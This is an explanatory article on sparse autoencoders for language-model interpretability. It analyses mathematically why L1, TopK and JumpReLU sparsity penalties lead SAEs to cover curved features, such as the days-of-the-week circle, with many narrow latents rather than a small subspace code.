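# Why sparsity penalties make sparse autoencoders cover curved features with many narrow latents

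## Sparse autoencoders, curved features and two ways to encode them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The SAE rewrites this vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Ideally, each direction corresponds to something a person could name, such as Arabic script or legal boilerplate, so that the sum gives a short description of what the layer represents at that word.

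Individual neurons do this job badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. An SAE therefore needs more directions than the vector has entries, often far more. *Towards Monosemanticity* used up to 131,072 directions for a layer of 512 neurons, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2024) used up to 16 million for activations from GPT-4.

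Some features do not fit the assumption behind this work, that a feature is a single direction present more or less strongly. In several language models, for example, the seven days of the week lie around a circle, which no single direction can cover. An SAE can represent the circle with a handful of directions that are used together at every point, or with dozens that each cover one short stretch. In the second case, someone who inspects the SAE one direction at a time finds dozens of small features where the model has one.

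### The network and its loss

Let x be the activation vector, and let the SAE have m hidden units, or latents. It computes

z = Ex + b

f = σ(z)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

The first two lines are the encoder. The matrix E and the offset b give every latent a score zᵢ, and the rule σ turns the scores into activations fᵢ, which are never negative and mostly zero. The third line is the decoder. Each latent adds its decoder direction dᵢ, a vector of length one, in the amount fᵢ, and c is a constant offset. (Older work calls the stock of directions a dictionary and its members atoms.)

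Because fᵢ cannot be negative, a latent can add its direction dᵢ but not subtract it. Ignoring the offset, a single latent can exactly reconstruct only the positive multiples of dᵢ, which form a ray from the origin. Points on the opposite side of the origin need another latent.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty S, weighted by λ. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) points out that, for a given training method and number of latents, more sparsity usually means a worse reconstruction. SAEs differ mainly in the rule σ and the penalty S, and three versions matter here.

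The L1 version, which Bricken and colleagues used, sets negative scores to zero (an operation known as ReLU) and charges for the sum of the activations:

fᵢ = max(zᵢ, 0), with S(f) = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ

This penalty is why the directions must have unit length. Without that constraint, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain, the SAE could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. L1 penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, so it pulls activations below the values that would reconstruct best.

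TopK drops the penalty and fixes the number of active latents in advance:

fᵢ = max(zᵢ, 0) if zᵢ is among the k largest scores, and 0 otherwise, with no S

*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) proposed keeping only the k highest activities and tested the idea on image classification. Gao and colleagues applied it to large language models. They added the max in the formula to their code as a safeguard, but it made no visible difference to training because the k largest scores are almost always positive.

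JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold θᵢ of its own, which training adjusts, and charges a flat fee per active latent:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise, with S(f) = the number of non-zero fᵢ

That number is the L0 of the input. Because L0 changes in jumps, gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the gradient of the average loss from the scores that fall close to a threshold. The sparsity penalty adjusts only the thresholds, so the encoder weights and decoder directions of a JumpReLU SAE train on reconstruction error alone. The same is true of a TopK SAE, whereas an L1 penalty also acts on the encoder weights.

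### Features that form a curve

Bricken and colleagues had already raised the possibility that some features are "feature manifolds" rather than one-dimensional. They noted that some of these manifolds would have no unique description as a finite set of one-dimensional features, and thought this might explain why bigger SAEs kept splitting features into more specific ones.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set of possible ones. Each feature has its own small subspace. This subspace is one-dimensional for an ordinary feature and has two or more dimensions for a feature manifold, whose possible values form a curve or surface within it.

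The standard example comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They took SAEs for two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, grouped latents whose decoder directions point in similar ways, and plotted what each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 one group laid out the days of the week in order around a circle. Others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. (The distance from the centre varied too, with something like intensity, so that the whole shape was closer to a cone.)

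Some of the models also use the circle. Engels and colleagues gave prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, which answered 31 and 29 of the 49 versions correctly. When they overwrote only the position on the circle, in early layers, the answers changed almost as much as when they replaced the layer's whole activation. GPT-2 got 8 of 49 right, so a model can have the circle without being able to use it for this arithmetic.

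The weekday circle may not be a continuous curve. Engels and colleagues noticed that the days sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between, though phrases such as "very early on Monday" did shift the activation a little towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the gaps, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved the activation around the circle at an early layer, later layers hardly responded near a day but responded sharply between days. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, like "very rainy", shifted it about as much. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. After subtracting the shift that context gives to all seven days together, they found that activations from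 ordinary web text formed seven clusters.

So the circular arrangement is real, but the evidence favours seven separate states over a continuous ring. An SAE that used seven latents, one per day, would therefore describe the days fairly. The objection that an SAE has broken up a single object applies only where the data fill the curve.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found better candidates in Llama-3.1-8B, where temperature, age, years and colours have curved arrangements. The colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it and lightness as a second coordinate. When the researchers moved activations along such shapes, the model's output changed smoothly, for instance in the colour names it gave for hex codes. This is encouraging but not decisive, because the same procedure also gave smooth changes between Wednesday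 and Thursday. Gupta and colleagues left colour for future work. In mathematics, a "manifold" is a shape that looks flat from close up. Bhalla and colleagues describe their use of the word as partly a convention and partly a hope.

### Two kinds of dimension

A circle of radius one is the set of points (cos t, sin t). The angle t is enough to locate a point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is one. The smallest flat subspace that contains the circle is a plane, so its embedding dimension is two. Both numbers stay the same when the circle lies in an activation space with thousands of dimensions.

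A helix, the shape of a coiled spring, adds a steady climb to the circle. Its points are (cos t, sin t, at), where a sets the steepness. One number, t, still locates a point, but the curve now needs three dimensions. The surface of a sphere also needs three, but locating a point on it takes two numbers, such as latitude and longitude. The helix therefore has the same intrinsic dimension as the circle and the same embedding dimension as the sphere, so comparing the three shapes can separate the effects of intrinsic and embedding dimension.

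Bhalla and colleagues write a general manifold as γ(θ)V + b, where θ holds the intrinsic coordinates, γ bends them into a shape, V places the shape in a flat subspace of the activation space, and b shifts it. The intrinsic dimension is the number of entries in θ. The embedding dimension, which they often call the "ambient dimension", is the number of rows in V.

### Two encodings of a circle

An SAE can encode a uniform distribution over the unit circle, centred on the origin, with four latents whose decoder directions point right, left, up and down. For the point at 37.5 degrees, the "right" latent has activation 0.79, the "up" latent has 0.61, and the other two are off. At 142.5 degrees, "left" is active instead of "right". Two latents are active everywhere except at the four points on the axes, where only one is. The encoder only has to compute the two coordinates and their negatives and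 apply a ReLU to each, and the reconstruction is exact.

This is a subspace code, in which a small fixed set of latents spans the manifold's subspace and represents every point on the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call this "subspace capture", and their theorem on when it occurs uses as many latents as the embedding dimension, which would be two for a circle. Forbidding negative activations raises the number to four. Two latents could be enough if the constant offset moved the circle to where both coordinates are positive. But the SAE adds its offset on every input, including those unrelated to this feature, so both latents would have to stay on all the time to cancel it.

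The alternative is to tile the circle with, for example, 24 latents, one every 15 degrees, each firing only near its own direction. If only the nearest latent fires, the error is largest midway between two directions, 7.5 degrees from each. The squared error there is sin²(7.5°), or about 0.017, compared with a squared length of one for the point itself. If the two nearest latents fire, the decoder can reconstruct any point exactly, because every point on the arc between two directions is a positive combination of them. The point at 37.5 degrees, for example, is the sum of its two neighbouring directions, each scaled by about 0.50. A one-layer encoder can only approximate the right activations along the arc, but adding latents makes the remaining error as small as desired.

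Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind on a bare circle, with 4, 8 and 24 latents. Each latent fired on an arc, and the arcs were shorter in SAEs with more latents.

The two encodings are less distinct than their names suggest. Each latent in the four-way code fires on only half the circle, so one could call the code a very coarse tiling. They differ in how they grow. The embedding dimension limits the size of a subspace code, whereas a tiling can always take more latents, with each covering less. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's plain-language companion to the paper by Bhalla and colleagues at the same interpretability company, compares the shared latents to a coordinate system and contrasts them with latents that each point at a single spot. For SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues report an intermediate case they call dilution, in which latents overlap a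 good deal but form no compact group.

Reconstruction error does not distinguish between the two encodings, since both can bring it close to zero. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with only one active latent per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly with latents placed densely throughout the space, but those latents would reveal no structure.

The preference has to come from the sparsity penalty, and Engels and colleagues offered an early argument for how. If only two latents span a two-dimensional feature, both have to be active to reconstruct it. A sparsity penalty discourages that, so the SAE is likely to learn many latents instead. This conclusion may well be right, but the argument is incomplete, because a tiling that reconstructs the circle exactly also has two latents active at almost every point, just like the four-latent subspace code.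 The two encodings therefore tie on the number of active latents, unless the tiling uses only one and leaves some error. They differ in total activation, which at 37.5 degrees is 1.40 in the subspace code and about 1.01 in the tiling. It remains to work out which of these differences the training objective rewards, and by how much.

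## A circle under the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty is λ times the total activation, so it favours the 24-latent tiling of the circle, which has less total activation than the four-latent subspace code. A short calculation gives the size of the advantage for any number of latents.

### The shortest route to a point

Ignoring the offset, an exact reconstruction writes x as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ. This sum is like a walk from the origin to x. Each active latent contributes a step in its decoder direction, and because the directions have length one, the length of the step is the activation. The total activation is therefore the distance walked, which can't be less than the straight-line distance:

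f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ ≥ ‖x‖

This is the triangle inequality. The two sides are equal only if every active latent points in exactly the direction of x.

Every point on the unit circle is a distance of 1 from the origin. In the four-latent code, a single step of length 1 reaches the point at 0 degrees. Reaching the point at 45 degrees takes a step to the right and a step up, each of length 0.707, for a total of 1.414. Extra latents shorten these indirect paths because they add decoder directions closer to the points between the original four.

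Suppose that N latents have evenly spaced directions and that a point lies in the gap between two neighbours, at an angle φ from the middle of the gap. Solving for the two activations that reconstruct the point gives a total of

cos φ / cos(π/N)

with angles in radians. The total is 1 at either end of the gap, where the point coincides with a decoder direction, and rises to 1/cos(π/N) in the middle. Its average over the gap, and so over the whole circle, is

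(N/π) tan(π/N)

This comes to 1.273 for four latents, 1.055 for eight and 1.006 for 24. For large N the excess over 1 is close to π²/(3N²), so doubling the number of latents cuts the excess to about a quarter. No tiling can bring the average below 1, so adding latents to the four-latent code can reduce the average total activation by at most 1 − π/4, or about 21%. Going from four latents to eight already reduces it by 17%.

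### Which latents fire

With 24 latents, many combinations can produce the same point. At 37.5 degrees, the two nearest directions need a total activation of 1.009, those at 15 and 60 degrees need 1.082, and those at 0 and 90 degrees need 1.402. The L1 penalty therefore favours the nearest pair.

This always happens for a geometric reason. Joining the tips of neighbouring decoder directions gives a polygon inside the circle. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues, 2010) describes the smallest total activation that reaches x as the factor by which the polygon must be scaled up for its boundary to reach x. At that size, x lies on one edge of the polygon, and the latents at the two ends of that edge fire. In two dimensions only neighbouring directions share an edge, as *Polar Polytopes and Recovery of Sparse Representations* (Plumbley) illustrates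 with small examples. A line between two non-neighbouring directions cuts through the inside of the polygon, so using that pair takes more activation than necessary.

### Shrinkage

So far the reconstruction has been exact, but exact reconstruction doesn't minimize the L1 training loss. Reducing an activation slightly lowers the penalty in proportion to the reduction, while the squared error grows only with the square of the reduction, so a small enough reduction always lowers the total loss.

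Take a latent that points exactly at a point on the unit circle. With activation f, its loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. For λ = 0.1 the best activation is 0.95. The squared error is then 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.095, for a total of 0.0975. In general the total is

λ − λ²/4

No set of latents, however large, can do better than this on the unit circle, because a reconstruction of length r has a penalty of at least λr, by the triangle inequality, and a squared error of at least (1 − r)².

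With a finite number of latents, the loss stays above this floor. The table gives the average loss and the length of the arc on which each latent fires, at λ = 0.1 and assuming every input gets the best possible activations.

| Latents | Average total activation for exact reconstruction | Best average loss at λ = 0.1 | Arc on which each latent fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.1224 | 174° |
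| 8 | 1.055 | 0.1026 | 88° |
| 16 | 1.013 | 0.0987 | 44° |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.0980 | 29° |
| 48 | 1.001 | 0.0976 | 15° |
| No limit | 1 | 0.0975 | none |

Going from four latents to infinitely many lowers the loss by about 20%. The absolute gain from tiling is smaller when the penalty is weaker, falling from 0.025 at λ = 0.1 to about 0.0027 at λ = 0.01.

For most points between two neighbouring latent directions, the SAE keeps both latents active because switching one off would barely reduce the L1 penalty and would leave a clear error. At 37.5 degrees, halfway between two of the 24 directions, the best loss is 0.098 with both latents active and 0.114 with only one. The total activation before shrinkage is 1.009 with both and 0.991 with one. Unlike a penalty on the number of active latents, L1 adds no fixed amount for each active latent. Using a single latent gives a lower loss only within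 about 0.4 degrees of its direction in the 24-latent tiling and within about 3 degrees in the four-latent code.

As Engels and colleagues predicted, L1 favours many narrow latents. This is because two latents close to a point on the circle need less total activation to reconstruct it than two that are far apart. L1 does not favour them by discouraging the use of two latents at once, since with the best activations, an average of 1.94 latents are active in the four-latent code and 1.95 in the 24-latent tiling.

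### The limits of a one-layer encoder

The figures in the table assume optimal activations for every input. In a standard SAE, each latent has to compute its activation with one weighted sum and a ReLU. With four latents, this gives exactly the optimal code when each latent computes max(dᵢ·x − λ/2, 0), where dᵢ·x is the dot product of its direction with the input.

With more than four latents, a weighted sum followed by a ReLU can no longer produce the best activations. As a point moves around the circle, a latent's best activation rises to a sharp peak at the latent's own direction and then falls, whereas the ReLU's output is a rounded bump. The peak is sharp because the latent's partner changes there from the neighbour on one side to the neighbour on the other.

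Adding latents to such an encoder does not necessarily reduce the L1 penalty. For example, eight evenly spaced latents, each computing half of max(dᵢ·x, 0), form two copies of the four-latent code, one rotated by 45 degrees. Each copy supplies half of the reconstruction. The reconstruction is exact, but four latents are active at almost every point and the average total activation is still 1.273. To lower it, the encoder has to subtract a threshold so that each latent fires only near its own direction. The latents' rounded activation curves then no longer add up to a perfect circle, which leaves some extra error.

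For example, suppose each of the eight latents computes max(1.205 dᵢ·x − 0.602, 0), so that it fires within 60 degrees of its direction. At λ = 0.1 the average loss is about 0.110. Four latents reach 0.1224 and eight could reach 0.1026 with perfect activations, so this encoder achieves about three fifths of the possible reduction. Training might well find a better arrangement, such as one that treats some of the eight latents differently from others, but it can't remove the problem entirely.

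O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a more general result about this difference, which they call the amortisation gap. When data are built from sparse combinations of more directions than the data have dimensions, a linear encoder followed by a simple nonlinearity can't recover all the combinations, even though the paper's conditions let an ideal method do so. Those conditions don't cover eight latents in a plane, but the obstacle is similar because the scores of all the latents are functions of the same few input coordinates.

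### Trained SAEs on the circle

The calculation predicts that adding latents to an L1 SAE on a bare circle will keep lowering the loss, but by rapidly shrinking amounts. The circle experiment by Michaud and colleagues tests this prediction. They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and plotted the final loss against the number of latents.

The loss fell gradually as the number of latents grew, and could keep falling until dozens of them covered the circle. Michaud and colleagues describe the reduction as slight, which fits the calculated maximum of around a fifth. They don't state the value of λ for this run, so the calculation can be compared with the shape of their curve but not with its height.

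The agreement matters because it shows that training spread the latents out around the circle, when it could have failed to find the tilings. A larger SAE can reach a lower loss, but gradient descent could get stuck with several latents pointing the same way. L1 does little to prevent that, since splitting an activation between two identical latents leaves the penalty unchanged. Michaud and colleagues mention that such duplicates could explain some of the near-identical decoder directions they found in SAEs trained on an image model.

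Their main concern is that features compete for latents. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, so a latent used for a common curved feature isn't available for a rarer feature that has none. They treat training as an allocation problem in which each additional latent goes wherever it reduces the average loss most. To make this tractable, they assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, though they acknowledge that real features violate both assumptions.

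Under the same assumptions, the ideal losses for the circle give a rough idea of how strongly it competes with other features for latents. At λ = 0.1, adding a fifth latent to the circle reduces the loss by about 0.0105 each time the circle is present, and adding a 25th reduces it by about 0.00004. The first latent for an ordinary feature, one with a single direction and length one, reduces the loss from 1 to 0.0975 each time that feature occurs. So a fifth latent on the circle reduces the average loss more than a latent for a new feature only if the new feature is at least 86 times rarer than the circle. For the 25th latent, the new feature would have to be more than 20,000 times rarer.

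A circle that occurs on one token in a hundred, competing with features that each occur on one token in a million, would get about 19 latents. That is enough to confuse someone inspecting latents one at a time, but it is a small share of an SAE with thousands. The exact number would change with a real encoder. The circle seems to be a fairly mild case because its loss approaches the floor quickly as latents are added. Spheres of higher dimension can absorb many more latents.

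### When the number of latents has no limit

The circle is one example of a general result about dictionary learning. Like SAE training, dictionary learning finds a set of directions and sparse activations that reconstruct the data. It has no encoder, so the activations for each datapoint can be chosen freely to minimise the loss.

This problem is normally non-convex, so an optimiser can settle at a local minimum, where no small change helps but a better solution exists elsewhere. Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008), in *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, showed that part of the difficulty comes from the limit on the number of directions. Suppose two datasets each have their own dictionary and activations. Placing the two dictionaries side by side gives a valid dictionary for the sum of the datasets, with a penalty no greater than the sum of their penalties, but this requires enough directions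 for both dictionaries. If the number of directions is unlimited, the smallest penalty needed to produce a given reconstruction is a norm, a measure of size that obeys the triangle inequality, and finding the best reconstruction becomes a convex problem.

They then worked out the solution for the case where the activations have an L1 penalty and the directions have length one. The norm is then the sum of the lengths of the reconstructed datapoints, and an optimal dictionary consists of the datapoints themselves, rescaled to length one. Each datapoint activates only its own copy, and its reconstruction is shorter than the original by a fixed amount, as on the circle. Datapoints shorter than that amount are not reconstructed.

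Bach and colleagues called this solution trivial, since a dictionary that lists the data gives no insight into their structure. They therefore added a second penalty, on the squares of the activations, which favours sharing directions between datapoints and so keeps the dictionary small. They also warned that a convex problem can still take exponential time to solve, that the required number of directions may be unbounded, and that an optimiser working directly on directions and activations can get stuck in local minima.

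Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, applied this line of reasoning to the problem that L1 SAEs approximate, with non-negative activations and a constant offset. The reformulation has three steps:

1. Longer directions with smaller activations can give the same reconstruction. Dorrell uses this freedom, following Bach and colleagues, to replace the unit-length rule with a penalty on each direction's squared length and on the square of its total activation over the dataset. The best solutions are the same, apart from scaling.
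2. For any given activations, a standard formula gives the best directions. Substituting the formula leaves a problem in the activations alone.
3. The remaining loss depends on the activations only through a table Q, which holds the dot product between the activation vectors of every pair of datapoints. The loss is a convex function of Q.

The number of latents now matters only because some tables Q take many latents to produce. For P datapoints, P(P + 1)/2 latents are always enough. With that many, the number of latents no longer restricts Q, so the problem is convex in Q and every local minimum is global.

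One global minimum has a separate latent for every datapoint. Dorrell's argument is the same as for the circle. If two latents with different directions are active on a datapoint, one new latent pointing straight at it can give the same reconstruction with less total activation. Datapoints on the same ray from the SAE's offset can share a latent, so the smallest dictionary that reaches the global minimum has one latent per ray. When the penalty is weak, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Points very close to the offset need no latent.

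Whether splitting stops depends on the shape of the data. Dorrell trained a 30-latent dictionary on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross, and only four latents ended up active, one for each arm. The cross lies in a plane, as the circle does, but it has only four rays. A circle with seven exact positions, which is roughly how Gupta and colleagues describe the days of the week, would have seven rays and reach the minimum L1 penalty with seven latents. If the data fill the circle completely, every point lies on a different ray, so splitting can continue indefinitely.

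Dorrell also derives a test for whether another latent would lower the loss. In the notation used here, it would if the reconstruction error on any datapoint is longer than λ/2. (Dorrell writes the penalty as 2λ times the total activation, so λ = 0.1 here corresponds to 0.05 there.) On the circle, the error for a point between two directions has length λ/2 divided by cos(π/N). At λ = 0.1 this is 0.0707 for four latents, 0.0541 for eight and 0.0504 for 24. The error stays above the threshold of 0.05 for any finite number of latents, so another latent would always lower the loss. The test doesn't measure the size of the reduction, which is very small by 24 latents.

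### How far the result reaches

The first reason for caution in applying this to real SAEs is the width it requires. Bhalla and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens. With that many datapoints, the convexity guarantee would require more than 10¹⁷ latents. Dorrell calls the setting unrealistic and uses it only to find out what splitting leads to.

Each datapoint on the circle is a position on one feature, whereas a language model's activation vector combines many features. In a language model, one latent per ray would therefore mean one latent for each combination of features that occurs, so the limiting dictionary would break up ordinary features as well as curved ones. At any practical width, the SAE has to reuse latents across many inputs. The theorem doesn't determine how many latents will go to a particular curve, and the allocation argument of Michaud and colleagues is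 more useful for that.

The encoder also limits which activations the autoencoder can produce. Dorrell studies ideal activations, and notes that a standard ReLU encoder can produce them when the decoder directions are all at least 90 degrees apart. This condition allows at most twice as many latents as dimensions. In a plane the maximum is four, which is the size of the subspace code, so the ideal theory is not exact for any finer tiling. The experiment on the circle suggests that the encoder's limits weaken the incentive to tile but don't remove it.

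Most of Dorrell's evidence for the wide limit comes from toy data, but Dorrell also tested a related prediction on a real model. In an optimal dictionary, if one latent fires only when a second latent fires, the two must have the same direction. On a circle, this rules out a latent whose arc lies entirely inside another latent's longer arc. Dorrell found no violations in about 14 million pairs of the more active latents in an L1 SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Some violations appeared when the same SAE processed German, French or computer code, so the check could detect them. This is decent evidence that trained L1 SAEs obey some of the constraints on optimal dictionaries, but not that they approach one latent per ray. Dorrell also didn't look specifically at curved features.

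## A circle under TopK and JumpReLU

TopK limits the number of active latents, and JumpReLU penalizes that number, rather than the sum of their activations. Since the four-latent subspace code and the 24-latent tiling activate the same number of latents, tiling has an advantage only if it lets the SAE use one latent where it would otherwise need two. Whether using one fewer latent helps depends on k, the penalty per active latent, and what else the input contains.

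### Why researchers replaced L1

Shrinkage was the main complaint about L1, and curved features had no part in the move away from it. Gao and colleagues gave shrinkage as one reason for TopK. They also wanted to set the number of active latents directly instead of tuning a penalty to reach it, and they found that TopK reconstructed better at the same sparsity.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" measured shrinkage by taking trained SAEs, fixing which latents were active on each input, and solving again for the non-negative activations that best reconstructed it. The activations rose on average in the L1 SAEs, but moved less and in no particular direction in the TopK SAEs. This correction closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two types, so shrinkage doesn't fully explain why the L1 SAEs reconstructed their inputs less well.

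Rajamanoharan and colleagues started from the problem that a latent's score, though high when its feature is present, can be slightly positive when the feature is absent. A ReLU keeps these small false scores. Lowering the latent's offset removes them, but also subtracts the same amount from every genuine activation. A JumpReLU threshold removes the small scores and leaves the large ones unchanged. On Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, JumpReLU SAEs with 131,000 latents reconstructed at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs of the same sparsity.

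Avoiding shrinkage is still a reason to choose TopK, for example in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which uses SAEs to study reasoning in language models. But sparsity penalties are still used, and *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds them to TopK SAEs for vision models, applying them to the activations before the k largest are selected.

For the circle, the change removes what made tiling attractive under L1, because neither TopK nor JumpReLU charges for total activation.

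### One active latent

With k = 1, a TopK SAE has to reconstruct each point from a single direction. If the nearest direction is at an angle φ from the point, the best activation is cos φ and the squared error is sin²φ. With N evenly spaced latents, φ is never more than π/N. Averaging sin²φ over the circle gives a mean squared error of

1/2 − (N/4π) sin(2π/N)

This is 0.182 for four latents, 0.050 for eight and 0.006 for 24. For large N it is close to π²/(3N²).

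The excess total activation under L1 follows the same approximation, but the L1 loss multiplies it by λ. Finer tiling therefore reduces the error with a single active latent about 1/λ times as much as it reduces the L1 loss, or ten times as much at λ = 0.1. For example, going from eight latents to 24 lowers the L1 loss by 0.0046 and the one-latent error by 0.044.

A one-layer encoder can also achieve this error exactly. If it scores each latent by the dot product of the latent's direction with the input, the nearest latent gets the highest score, cos φ, which is also the activation it needs. Gao and colleagues initialize their encoder this way, as the transpose of the decoder, and remark that an infinitely wide TopK SAE would already be optimal at initialization.

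### Two active latents

With k = 2, the incentive to use many narrow latents disappears. TopK's loss contains only reconstruction error, and two latents can reconstruct any point on the circle exactly, whether they are 90 degrees apart or 15. Four latents already bring the error to zero, so a fifth cannot reduce it. The same holds for any larger k, as long as the circle is the only feature.

The smaller code even has a slight advantage, because the encoder can compute the four-latent activations exactly but can only approximate those of a finer tiling. With eight evenly spaced latents that share one scale and one offset, the lowest possible mean squared error is about 0.009. An SAE with eight latents can still reach zero error by using four of them and leaving the others inactive.

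TopK training normally includes an extra loss that revives inactive latents by training them to model the remaining reconstruction error. When four latents reconstruct a circle perfectly, there is no error left for the inactive ones to model. The subspace code and the tiling therefore have the same loss when the activations are ideal, and the subspace code has a slightly lower loss with a real encoder. Gradient descent could still settle on a tiling, but the loss doesn't favor one.

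### A price for each active latent

For JumpReLU, μ denotes the penalty for each active latent, to distinguish it from the L1 weight λ. On the circle, using two latents incurs a penalty of 2μ and leaves no error, while using one incurs a penalty of μ and leaves an error of sin²φ.

Suppose first that every point has to use the same number of latents. One latent then beats two if the average one-latent error is below μ, which happens once N exceeds about

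π/√(3μ)

Each point can use one or two latents, whichever gives the lower loss. The second latent lowers the loss only where sin²φ is greater than μ, so points close to a decoder direction use one latent and points further away use two. Once the directions are dense enough, every point is close enough to one of them to use a single latent.

| Price μ | Latents at which one beats two on average | Angle within which one latent is cheaper | Latents needed for one to be cheaper everywhere |
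|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 6 | 18.4° | 10 |
| 0.01 | about 18 | 5.7° | 32 |
| 0.001 | about 57 | 1.8° | 100 |

Because the number of active latents can vary from point to point, tiling starts to lower the loss well before the break-even number. At μ = 0.1, the best average loss is 0.173 with four latents, 0.146 with eight and 0.106 with 24, and no number of latents brings it below 0.1. Up to the ninth, each new latent lowers the loss by 0.0068 because it adds another stretch of the circle where one latent is enough. From about ten latents on, the gains shrink as they do for TopK with k = 1.

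Going from four latents to infinitely many thus lowers the loss by about 42%, compared with about 20% under L1 at λ = 0.1. A smaller μ makes the possible reduction smaller but spreads it over more latents. At μ = 0.01, the total reduction is only 0.009, but it takes 32 latents before one active latent is enough at every point on the circle.

These numbers are for a circle of radius one. On a circle of radius r, every squared error is r² times as large, so a penalty of μ has the same effect as a penalty of μ/r² on the unit circle. A small circle therefore reaches the one-latent stage with fewer latents than a large one at the same penalty.

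As under L1, the circle has to compete with other features for latents. If the circle occurs on one token in a hundred and ordinary features each occur on one in a million, as before, the circle would get about 42 latents at μ = 0.1, compared with about 19 under L1 at λ = 0.1. The incentive for fine tiling is ten times as strong, but the number of latents only about doubles, because the gain from another latent falls with the cube of the number the circle already has.

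### How the thresholds produce a tiling

Raising a latent's threshold slightly switches the latent off for inputs whose scores were just above the old threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that training balances the error this adds against the sparsity penalty it removes. In the four-latent code, switching off a latent with activation θ adds θ² to the squared error, so the two balance at θ = √μ, or 0.316 for μ = 0.1. This threshold gives exactly the ideal choice between using one latent and using two.

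A fine tiling needs much higher thresholds. If each of N latents scores inputs by its plain dot product and has a threshold of cos(π/N), it fires only on its own arc and its activation is still the correct cos φ. The threshold is 0.924 for eight latents and 0.991 for 24. A ReLU can't do this, because narrowing its arc means subtracting from its output. At μ = 0.1, seven latents tiled this way have a loss of 0.165, lower than the four-latent code's 0.173.

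It's less clear that training will find such a tiling. The sparsity penalty acts only on the thresholds, so nothing directly moves the decoder directions to places where fewer latents would be enough. The thresholds also have to match closely. If they are too high, no latent fires in the gaps between arcs. If they are too low, two neighbours fire together near the boundary, each with almost its full activation, and the reconstruction is nearly twice as long as it should be. Michaud and colleagues did find that JumpReLU SAEs kept improving with more latents on hollow spheres, though they used a smooth penalty instead of a fixed penalty for each active latent.

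Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of fine tiling in Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Latents that tile a curve finely should have decoder directions close to those of their neighbours. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a very close neighbour. In some SAEs, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. But in the one SAE where they examined these latents, every such neighbour was dead, meaning it never fired in more than 250 million tokens.

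On a circle, a similarity above 0.97 between neighbours requires at least 26 evenly spaced latents. The result is good evidence that this SAE, which has about 262,000 latents, contains no circle tiled that finely with live latents. It doesn't rule out coarser tilings, since neighbours among 12 evenly spaced latents would have a similarity of only 0.87. Michaud and colleagues wondered whether the dead latents had once been part of a tiling, until training switched off one of each close pair to reduce L0. That would fit the argument about the sparsity penalty, but they had no direct evidence that this had happened.

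### When features share k slots

TopK has no explicit sparsity penalty, and a circle alone doesn't push it to tile when k is at least 2. But a language model's activation vector combines many features, which must share the k latents that can be active at once, so each latent used for the circle leaves one fewer for the other features.

Suppose that k = 4 and that an input contains a point at 37.5 degrees on the circle and three ordinary features with lengths 1, 0.7 and 0.3, all in perpendicular directions. With the four-latent code, the point takes two slots and the other features take three, one more in total than k allows. Dropping the weakest feature gives the smallest squared error, 0.3² = 0.09. With 24 latents on the circle, a single slot reconstructs the point with a squared error of 0.017, and all three ordinary features stay. Tiling the circle therefore reduces the error even though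 the loss contains no sparsity penalty.

One more slot would reduce the error elsewhere by 0.09. This amount has the same effect on the circle as μ does in JumpReLU training, but it changes from input to input. If the weakest feature were absent, the four slots would be enough for everything, so the amount would be zero and the tiling would save nothing.

*Priors in Time* (2025) expresses this with Lagrange multipliers, which turn a limit into an equivalent penalty. TopK applies its limit to each input separately, so each input has its own multiplier. When k is small compared with the number of features present, most inputs have a large multiplier, which favors tiling. When k is large, using another latent often carries no penalty. Bhalla and colleagues found that the encodings in TopK SAEs change with k when several curved shapes are mixed together.

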